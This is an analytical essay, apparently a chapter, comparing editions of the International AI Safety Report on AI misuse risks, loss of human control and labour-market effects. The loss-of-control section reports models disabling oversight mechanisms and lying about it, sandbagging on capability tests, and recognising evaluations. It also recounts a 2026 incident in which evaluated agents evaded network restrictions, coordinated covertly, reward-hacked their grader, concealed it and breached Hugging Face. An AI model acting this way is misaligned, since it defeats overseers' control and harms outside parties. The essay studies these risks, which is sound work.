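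How much AI raises the chance of success depends on which steps it improves. Suppose a hypothetical project has five difficult steps and a novice has a 30% chance of managing each one, which gives about a 0.24% chance of completing all five. If AI raises the chance at the planning step to 90% and doesn't help with the others, the total triples but stays below 1%. If AI multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4, the total rises more than fivefold, to about 1.3%. Nearly all attempts would fail in either case. Whether 1.3% is alarming depends on how much damage a success would do and how many people would try, and there is little public evidence about how many would.

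Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. Bengio wrote in 2025 that key information about malicious actors, the technical problems that stop them, and some assessments of AI models was confidential. The 2026 edition adds that data on how states use AI in this field is often classified. Independent researchers who run a realistic study or publish its results may break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

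Secrecy is a particular problem for an international report. A government with a large intelligence service may know a lot about why past programmes failed, but its nominee can't include that knowledge in comments on a draft. The panel can therefore agree only about the public evidence, and readers can't tell whether a silent member knows something that would change the conclusion. There is a good reason for the secrecy, though, because a full account of what stops attackers would show them which problems to solve.

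### The claim about cyberattacks

| Edition | Stated as established | Stated as disputed or unknown | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI can carry out simple attacks and reduces the skill an attacker needs | Whether it will automate sophisticated attacks and favour attackers over defenders | Experiments with basic challenges and very insecure websites |
| January 2025 | Attackers are beginning to use AI, and the risk is "growing but currently limited" | Its effect on the balance between attackers and defenders | Competitions; flaws found in real software; reports on state-sponsored groups |
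| February 2026 | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall; who gains more | Competitions; reports by AI and security companies; one largely automated intrusion |

The evidence on cyberattacks is much better than the evidence on biological weapons, because researchers can test AI on real software without endangering anyone and real attackers leave traces.

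The leading example in the executive summary of the 2026 edition is a competition in which "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to get into a system or damage it. The percentage is correct, but the description is misleading.

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest. The organisers planted artificial flaws in the software. The seven finalist systems together found 77% of them, more than any one system found alone, according to the ACTION AI Institute, whose research underlay one of the entries.

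In the full section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues do explain that the organisers had planted the flaws, but they again credit one system with finding 77% of them. They also place it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That ranking cannot be from this contest, in which seven automated systems reached the final from a field of about 90 teams, and probably comes from another competition.

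The error exaggerates what one system could do, but AI did improve quickly at this work. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the competing systems together found 37% of the planted flaws (22 of 59) and repaired 25% at the 2024 semifinal. In the final a year later, they found 77% and repaired 61%, taking 45 minutes on average, the news site CyberScoop reported. The two rounds used different flaws, so the comparison is approximate. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

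Percentages from different tests can't be combined into one trend. In the first full report, Bengio had already written that a single model, o1, detected 79% of the flaws in a test based on the same competition, compared with 21% for the older GPT-4o. Comparing that 79% with the 77% in the next edition would suggest that AI had stopped improving. Results in 2025 also varied greatly with difficulty. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

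### What attackers have done with AI

At the time of the January 2025 edition, the evidence of real use mostly showed state-sponsored groups using AI to prepare for attacks, such as by translating technical papers, studying published software flaws and debugging their code. By the next edition, criminals could buy ready-made AI hacking tools on underground markets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions.

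Bengio and colleagues added that no one had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents in 2026 have since undermined that statement, although no attacker ordered them.

It is harder to show that AI has increased the total damage. The 2026 edition reports that identity-based attacks, in which criminals obtain or imitate someone's credentials, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. It says AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords and other information. The amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups, which extort money from their victims, rose by about 93%, but the report describes AI's contribution to this as limited and probably secondary. Attack figures can also rise because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

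Most of this evidence comes from AI developers and security companies. Developers can see how people misuse their own services, but not what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private computer, so they probably miss many cases. Security companies sell protection, so they have an incentive to overstate the threat. Nobody knows the size of either bias.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

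AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. In the first full report, Bengio argued that AI would probably favour attackers only if it automated their work but not the corresponding defence, or if attackers had access to the best AI while some defenders did not.

The second condition is easy to imagine. A hospital may have little money for security and many old computer systems, and an electricity company must test new tools carefully before relying on them. Attackers don't have these constraints. Repairs also take time. Many systems remained exposed to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used software, for weeks even though a fix was available. If AI finds a flaw in 45 minutes and a hospital needs three weeks to install the fix, the attacker benefits even when both sides have the same AI.

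There are also good arguments that AI helps defenders. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and no attacker can use a flaw once it is repaired. AI might also rewrite large amounts of old software to make it safer. DARPA designed its competition with defense in mind, and *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presented the systems as open-source tools for protecting critical software, although attackers can download them too. The final also showed that repair can lag behind discovery. Of the 18 unknown flaws, the systems repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs.

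In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months' head start, but many institutions need much longer than that to replace old software.

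### Political manipulation and the gap between capability and harm

The report has made more cautious claims about political manipulation, although the experiments on it are larger. Its January 2025 edition found "no scientific consensus" on the expected impact of AI-made content meant to manipulate public opinion. A review of 99 studies of fake news had found only eight that tried to measure direct effects.

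By 2026, experiments had clearly shown that AI can persuade people. In one with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved agreement with a political claim by about 21 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by people moved it by 23. In another, AI changed people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points and human persuaders changed them by nine. But Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation with AI was widespread outside the laboratory, or more effective there than manipulation by people. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, although this figure leaves out anything the platforms failed to recognise.

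A propagandist in an election has to find an audience, whereas an experiment provides one. Finding an audience often costs more than writing the message, and voters also hear from the other side. Cheap and convincing text may therefore change little if distribution was already the main difficulty.

Experts agree most easily about capability because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test. Estimates of harm also need assumptions about people, such as how many want to make a weapon, how soon a hospital installs a software fix, and whether a voter believes a message. A government that wants strict controls can cite o1's plans and the 77% result, while one that wants few controls can cite the laboratory failures and the lack of proof that AI has made cyberattacks worse overall.

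Better records of cyberattacks could narrow the dispute over hacking within a few years. For biological weapons, the clearest evidence of harm would be an attack, so governments will have to decide on precautions using capability tests and indirect evidence about the remaining barriers to such an attack.

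## Loss of human control over AI

The International AI Safety Report treats the probability of loss of control as one of the most contested questions it covers. Experts disagree about whether AI will ever have the necessary abilities, whether it would use them, and whether people could stop it. They mostly agree, however, about how well AI performs on tests of hacking and biology.

### The definition and its three conditions

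In the first full report, Bengio defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. By his definition, people had lost control only if they had "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Both editions concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. They give much less space to the "passive" kind, in which people hand over important decisions to AI and stop checking them.

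The 2025 edition named two conditions for active loss of control, and the 2026 edition added a third. One condition is that AI systems have capabilities that could undermine control. The 2026 edition lists seven such capabilities, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and making copies of themselves. Bengio and colleagues defined these by observable behaviour, so a system is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Experts don't know which combination of capabilities would be enough. That depends partly on the safeguards, since a weak monitor is easier to evade than a strong one.

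The systems would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against human control. Someone might instruct them to do so, out of malice or a belief that AI should replace humanity, a view that one founding figure of modern machine learning has defended. Researchers worry more about misalignment, a tendency of systems to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers or users without being instructed to.

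The condition added in 2026 is a setting that gives the systems an opportunity to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues described a setting by how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. A model that answers customers' questions in a chat window has few opportunities to copy itself, but it has many more if a company lets it rent cloud computers and run its own code on them.

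Loss of control requires all three conditions to hold at once, so removing any one of them prevents it. The sceptic's position is therefore easier to argue, because it needs a good reason to doubt only one condition, while someone who expects loss of control has to defend three separate predictions.

### Two claims in the 2025 edition

In January 2025, Bengio reported "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The main text was more emphatic, stating that experts agreed the capabilities AI then had did not create "any meaningful risk" of active loss of control.

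Experts disagreed about whether humans could lose control of AI in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome could be so severe. The report's section on loss of control contains no dissenting view, but the panel agreed only that experts were divided on the question.

The two claims are compatible because the second depends on how fast AI improves, which experts also dispute. Bengio wrote that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI becoming capable enough within several years, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower.

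Neither edition gives a probability or the number of experts who hold each position. Geoffrey Hinton told CBS in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control from humans. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This variation suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. The survey also predates the agents that now dominate the debate.

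### Why some experts expect loss of control

The case for concern usually starts with how developers train AI. They cannot specify everything they want, so they reward outputs that people rate highly, and a system may learn to please the raters rather than do what the developers intended. Researchers call this goal misspecification. In one study that Bengio cited, people with limited time rated summaries written by an AI system. Training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

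A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. In a more dangerous version of this, a system that can tell when people are observing it could, in principle, learn to behave well only then. Bengio compared this to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home.

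The next step in the argument is that most goals are harder to achieve reliably if someone may interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent interference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a senior adviser to both full reports, imagined a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

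Some mathematical models support this step. They suggest that most of the ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to evade control or seek power. Bengio pointed out that some of the main models wrongly treat all of those ways as equally likely. Training makes some more likely than others, so an outcome that most of them lead to may still be unlikely. Many of the models also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose AI.

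The most pessimistic researchers think this argument is close to decisive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

### Why others doubt it or give it a modest chance

Experts who find loss of control implausible argue either that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They can point to some progress on misalignment. Training with human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of unwanted output, such as offensive text, and AI tools already help people judge other AI systems' work faster or more accurately. But people find it harder to judge outputs as tasks become more complex, and more capable systems seem better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback. Bengio called the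 evidence on whether these problems will get easier "mixed".

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the sceptical case more fully than any of the report's other contributors. Kapoor was in the writing group for both full reports. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They object to treating AI like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

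The middle position rests on how severe the harm could be and how long it would take to prepare. If the risk is real, reducing it will require years of technical work and new public institutions. By the time the danger was obvious, it might be too late to start, particularly if progress was fast and AI systems hid their misalignment. This is an acute case of what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of losing control of AI fits this position well enough, although that chance is "modest" only compared with the higher forecasts of Yudkowsky and Soares.

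It is also uncertain how severe a loss of control would be. Some researchers think humanity could end up marginalised or extinct, as other species have when people took control of their environment. Bengio made a milder comparison to computer viruses, which have spread in large numbers and are nearly impossible to eradicate, but have not brought down the internet. He also wrote that researchers had described only "in broad strokes" how loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

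### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues still concluded that AI systems could not cause loss of control, but they no longer described this as a consensus. They wrote that systems showed "early signs" of the relevant capabilities, but not at the necessary level. They also described two positions on the future instead of three. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to merit attention because of its potential severity. They no longer listed separately the experts who considered it likely, and they left out the time frame of "several years". They did not explain these changes, which are therefore weak evidence that opinion had moved.

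The International AI Safety Report gave several reasons for thinking that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted poorly to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks they would face if they tried to rent computers to copy themselves onto. In laboratories, models had shown rudimentary forms of dangerous behaviour, but they usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

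The most important new finding was that leading models distinguished tests from real use more often than before. During one evaluation, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that the task might be a test of whether it would deliberately perform badly. In some other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and never sees a model try to evade monitoring. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate of such attempts is below about 0.3%. If the model recognises most of the tests, the same result reveals little about how it will behave elsewhere, although recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave worse outside it. Test recognition also weakens the evidence that current systems are safe, because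 that evidence comes partly from tests.

At the summit in India in February 2026, Bengio identified the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key change since the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These agents could work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other with less human oversight.

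### The breach of Hugging Face

Five months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI did several of these things at once, with no person directing the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary on the website of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dates the activity to between May and July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

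OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

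The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The incident was therefore a large and damaging example of what the 2026 edition calls "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the intended task.

### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, its first on a single topic. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said in its accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that all three conditions for loss of control had been present in "a real system, not a laboratory".

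The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It considered a second lesson more serious, which was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel left open whether today's safeguards would still work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

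The panel warned in its press release that the agents' shutdown was "no assurance" that people could reliably control AI agents today, particularly as the agents improve. The summary on its website makes a narrower claim, that stopping the agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. It does not cast doubt on control over current systems.

The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing. However, it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. It reviewed how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage serious risks, but made no recommendations. It also said that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern.

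Two days later, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* went well beyond the brief. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and proposed licences for the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance, although he acknowledged that the future was "uncertain and debated". He also answered suspicions that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, saying that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

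Bengio leads the bodies behind both the UN brief and the International AI Safety Report, and the three conditions appear in the work of both, so the brief does not independently confirm the report's approach. The evidence of what the agents did comes from the two companies and METR's investigation rather than from Bengio. However, OpenAI controlled the METR investigators' access.

### How sceptics read the incident

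Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argued that the OpenAI incident was mainly a security failure. They said that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, but that OpenAI had not used them adequately. They recommended spending additional money on control, meaning measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned, before spending more on alignment. But they also wrote that controlling increasingly capable agents was an unsolved problem and that new policies were urgent.

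The incident also supported part of Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument. They expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm, which gives society time to respond. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were bad at hiding their activity, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

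Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected the panel's framing of the problem as misalignment. They argued that the agents worked as designed, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. In their view, calling agents misaligned shifts the blame from the company to its product, and holding companies liable for damage would justify action without any claim about extinction.

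The panel had considered liability and wrote in the brief that courts would struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one company to pay. The last point seriously limits liability as a deterrent, because a company that can lose at most everything it owns has little financial reason to treat a far worse disaster differently from one that bankrupts it. That limit hardly applies to harm on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, and there Tucker and colleagues have a strong case.

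They also objected to the panel's language. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it describes agents as "willingly" accepting a risk to benefit their group. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) made the same complaint about a podcaster's description of the agents as a series of "AI civilizations". He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who found such language misleading but thought the incident showed a need to "massively improve" testing and containment.

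This objection is strongest against claims about why the agents acted as they did, because those claims rely on reading the text the agents produced. It is weaker against the record of what they did, because establishing that agents got past network restrictions or entered another company's systems doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

The sceptics and the more worried researchers largely agree on how OpenAI could have prevented the July breach. Security specialists emphasise the setting that gave the agents an opportunity, while alignment researchers emphasise the agents' tendency to take it. Removing either would have prevented the breach. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, published by the IAPS, an American think tank that called the incident a "clear warning shot", cited media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach.

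They disagree about which condition will be easier to prevent as AI improves. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in a company's defences in each test run. With 100 runs, the chance that at least one agent gets out is about 1%, but with 10,000 runs it is 63%. If the agents can also share what they find, one success may be enough for all of them. Containment has to be extremely reliable at that scale, which is a reason to work on alignment too. But developers cannot easily verify that a model is aligned if it recognises their tests, so they also have reason to keep improving containment.

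### Whether the consensus about current systems still holds

| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition | UN panel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | The same, but regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
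| AI systems of the time | Broad consensus that they lack the capabilities | Early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level | No assurance that people can reliably control agents |
| Later outcomes | Implausible, likely, or a modest risk that deserves attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | No estimate of probability or timing |

The January 2025 consensus was about systems such as OpenAI's o1, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that it was wrong about them. But it does not necessarily hold for the much more capable systems of December 2026.

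The July breach was not a loss of control under either edition's definition, because people stopped the agents and recovered the affected systems. It comes closer to meeting the UN panel's definition, which does not require the loss to be permanent or hard to reverse. For a time, OpenAI was not directing or constraining hundreds of its own agents. Even so, the panel described the incident as a warning about a possible route to loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are less worried, call such events "loss-of-control incidents", so the same phrase can refer to an ordinary, reversible failure or to the end of human authority.

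Some of the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave in February 2026 have also weakened. They wrote that dangerous behaviour had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories and that agents could not sustain long operations. In July, agents coordinated an attack on a real company over six days. The observation that such behaviour is usually detectable has held up better, but the agents' activity had begun in May.

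The old claim is still plausible in a narrow form, that no current AI system could escape permanently and resist a determined effort to stop it. Nobody has shown that one could, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged the agents to be far from causing serious harm. No organisation has surveyed researchers on this narrow claim since the breach, so the extent of expert agreement is unknown. The broader claim, that current capabilities create no meaningful risk of active loss of control, is no longer a consensus. The UN panel contradicted it in its press release, and even prominent sceptics now call for urgent action on agents.

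### Countries and schools of thought

The remaining disagreement does not follow national lines. Russell, who has warned about loss of control for years, and Narayanan, who doubts the catastrophic scenarios, both work in the United States. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, who rejected the UN panel's framing, work in Sweden.

Chinese and Western researchers have also signed the same statement on extinction risk. The 2023 statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers and executives, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among the Chinese signatories were Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel for the first full report, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a senior adviser to both full editions.

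Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, repeated the main findings of the UN panel's brief without disputing them, including the warning about agents that adopt their own goals (*Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling*, 2026). This is only weak evidence of the Chinese government's position, since the failure was at an American company and the report was easy to publish. But Chinese officials have themselves raised the risk of losing control of AI.

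The deeper division is between schools of researchers. Many alignment researchers see the breach as an early form of a problem that will grow as AI becomes more capable. Many security specialists think it happened because the company neglected established precautions, and critics of the industry see it as a matter of corporate responsibility. The security explanation will become harder to defend if agents repeatedly escape from companies that use the best available controls, but the case for treating misalignment as the main danger will weaken if those controls keep working as agents improve.

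National interests are more likely to divide people over what to do. Bengio wrote in 2025 that competition between countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead. Two governments could therefore agree that loss of control is possible and still each refuse to slow down unless the other did so first.

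## Effects on jobs and on human autonomy

The 2026 edition has sections on only two systemic risks (harms from the wide use of AI), which are AI's effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues found no sign that AI had changed total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They wrote that economists disagree about how large future effects will be. Much of the research behind the new section on autonomy is at an early stage.

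### What the economists disagree about

Some economists expect new jobs to replace those that AI eliminates, while others argue that automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Forecasts differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

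Both sides accept that AI will take over some of the tasks that make up a job. The effect on employment then depends on demand. Suppose an AI tool lets each of a call centre's 100 agents handle 14% more calls, the average gain in a customer service study that Bengio cited in 2025. The centre then needs only 88 agents for the same number of calls. But if the lower cost leads its clients to send 25% more calls, it needs 110.

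The more optimistic economists also expect AI to create new tasks for people, as earlier technologies did. Humlum and Vestergaard found some early signs of this when they surveyed workers in 11 occupations in Denmark. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Among users whose employers did nothing, the figure was 8%.

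These arguments fail if AI can do the whole job. If AI answers every call at a call centre, the centre needs more computing power when demand grows, but no additional human agents. New tasks help workers only if people can do them more cheaply than AI can. Bengio and colleagues traced much of the disagreement among economists to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks at lower cost than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

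The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an economist can expect small effects from the AI of the next few years and still think that AI able to do almost everything would push wages down. The 2026 edition presents the pessimistic view in this conditional form. In the previous edition, Bengio reported that some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years.

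The effect on workers also depends on how quickly AI is adopted, since slow change would give people time to retrain or retire. Fast change could do lasting harm even if jobs return, because workers who lose a job involuntarily and find another may still earn 5–30% less for up to 20 years. Past technologies often took decades to spread, and one study that Bengio cited found that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could automate were worth automating at current costs. However, AI has spread quickly in the United States, where 46% of workers were using it by mid-2025, up from 30% the previous December.

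Employment and wages can also move in opposite directions, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. If AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do it, so employment can grow while pay falls. If AI takes over the simple parts, the remaining work requires more skill, which raises pay but leaves fewer jobs.

### What the employment data show

The finding of no overall effect rests mainly on studies from Denmark and the United States. For Denmark, Bengio and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard's paper on who uses ChatGPT, but the two economists report their results on earnings and employment in a different paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar workers who did not use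 chatbots. The average difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction.

The American study, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), looked at how the mix of occupations had changed. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. The study also found no relationship between employment or unemployment and "exposure", an estimate of how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks.

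Stable total employment can hide losses in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Bengio and colleagues also cite a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

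The American gap has since widened from 15% to 19% in a year on the same measure, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Employment in the young workers' age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so the gap does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and in those that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. This could explain why experienced workers, who have more unwritten knowledge, have done better.

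It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began too early. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall started in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms.

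The Danish data are the strongest evidence against blaming AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among early-career workers in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers more than other firms. Firms might still be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later, which this comparison would miss. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks reliably.

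More recent figures are still inconclusive. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which uses American data up to mid-2026, found no detectable change in employment, but all its estimates were slightly negative. In one, employment was 0.6% lower in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, with a margin of error that runs from about 3% lower to about 2% higher. A modest loss of jobs could easily go undetected in data this imprecise.

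### Call centres and the stakes for different countries

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses, because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number of workers had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

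The contact centre industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its main locations. In June 2026 the national contact centre association counted 1.68 million workers, up 4% (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, found that employment was growing more slowly even as revenue continued to rise.

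Both sets of figures can be right, because the decline began in rich countries and some of the work may have moved. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by lowering language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI helps a worker in Manila take calls that a worker in Ohio used to handle, Philippine employment can grow while the world total falls.

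The call centre figures therefore don't clearly support either side. They are some evidence that AI is reducing employment in one very exposed occupation, but the optimists expect such losses and argue that other work will replace the lost jobs. Revelio Labs found that half of the workers who moved on in the middle-income countries it studied went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This shows that many people found work, but it doesn't show that AI created that work.

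The stakes are unusually high for the Philippines, where outsourcing brings in more than 8% of GDP and about 70% of the work comes from North America, according to Hiru News. Other governments may also want the jobs back, so employment could fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) described preparations in the Philippines and India to resist American plans.

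In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", without naming a country. But evidence from Denmark and the United States, both rich countries where employers can hire and fire easily, is of little use for judging the effect on a country that depends on running call centres for them. Results differ even among rich countries. Australia's employment department, DEWR, found no broad deterioration for young workers or graduates there.

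Exposure estimates can also mislead about which countries have the most to fear from AI. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, compared with 40% in emerging ones, but poorer countries may also have less to gain. One study cited in the 2026 edition estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. If automation makes it cheaper for rich countries to do the work at home, poorer ones could lose a traditional route to development. The Philippines and India, which both have nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, could accept the summary's sentence and still have good reason to worry about what it leaves out.

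### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Labour economists have more data on outcomes than experts on biological weapons, who can test what a model knows but have no AI-assisted attacks to study. Governments also keep some of the evidence on biological weapons secret. Payroll and tax records show what has happened to millions of workers, but not how much of it AI caused. Few countries collect data on which workers and firms use AI, so economists often have to rely on estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI.

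Better records of AI use would help answer that question, but they would do less to settle the dispute about the future, because the two sides disagree about how an economy would respond to AI that can do nearly everything. If employment is still stable in 2028, optimists can say that new work has replaced the old, and pessimists can say that AI is not yet cheap and capable enough. A more useful test would be to follow occupations where AI already does most of the work at lower cost and see whether employers there find new tasks that people still do better.

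### Evidence on human autonomy

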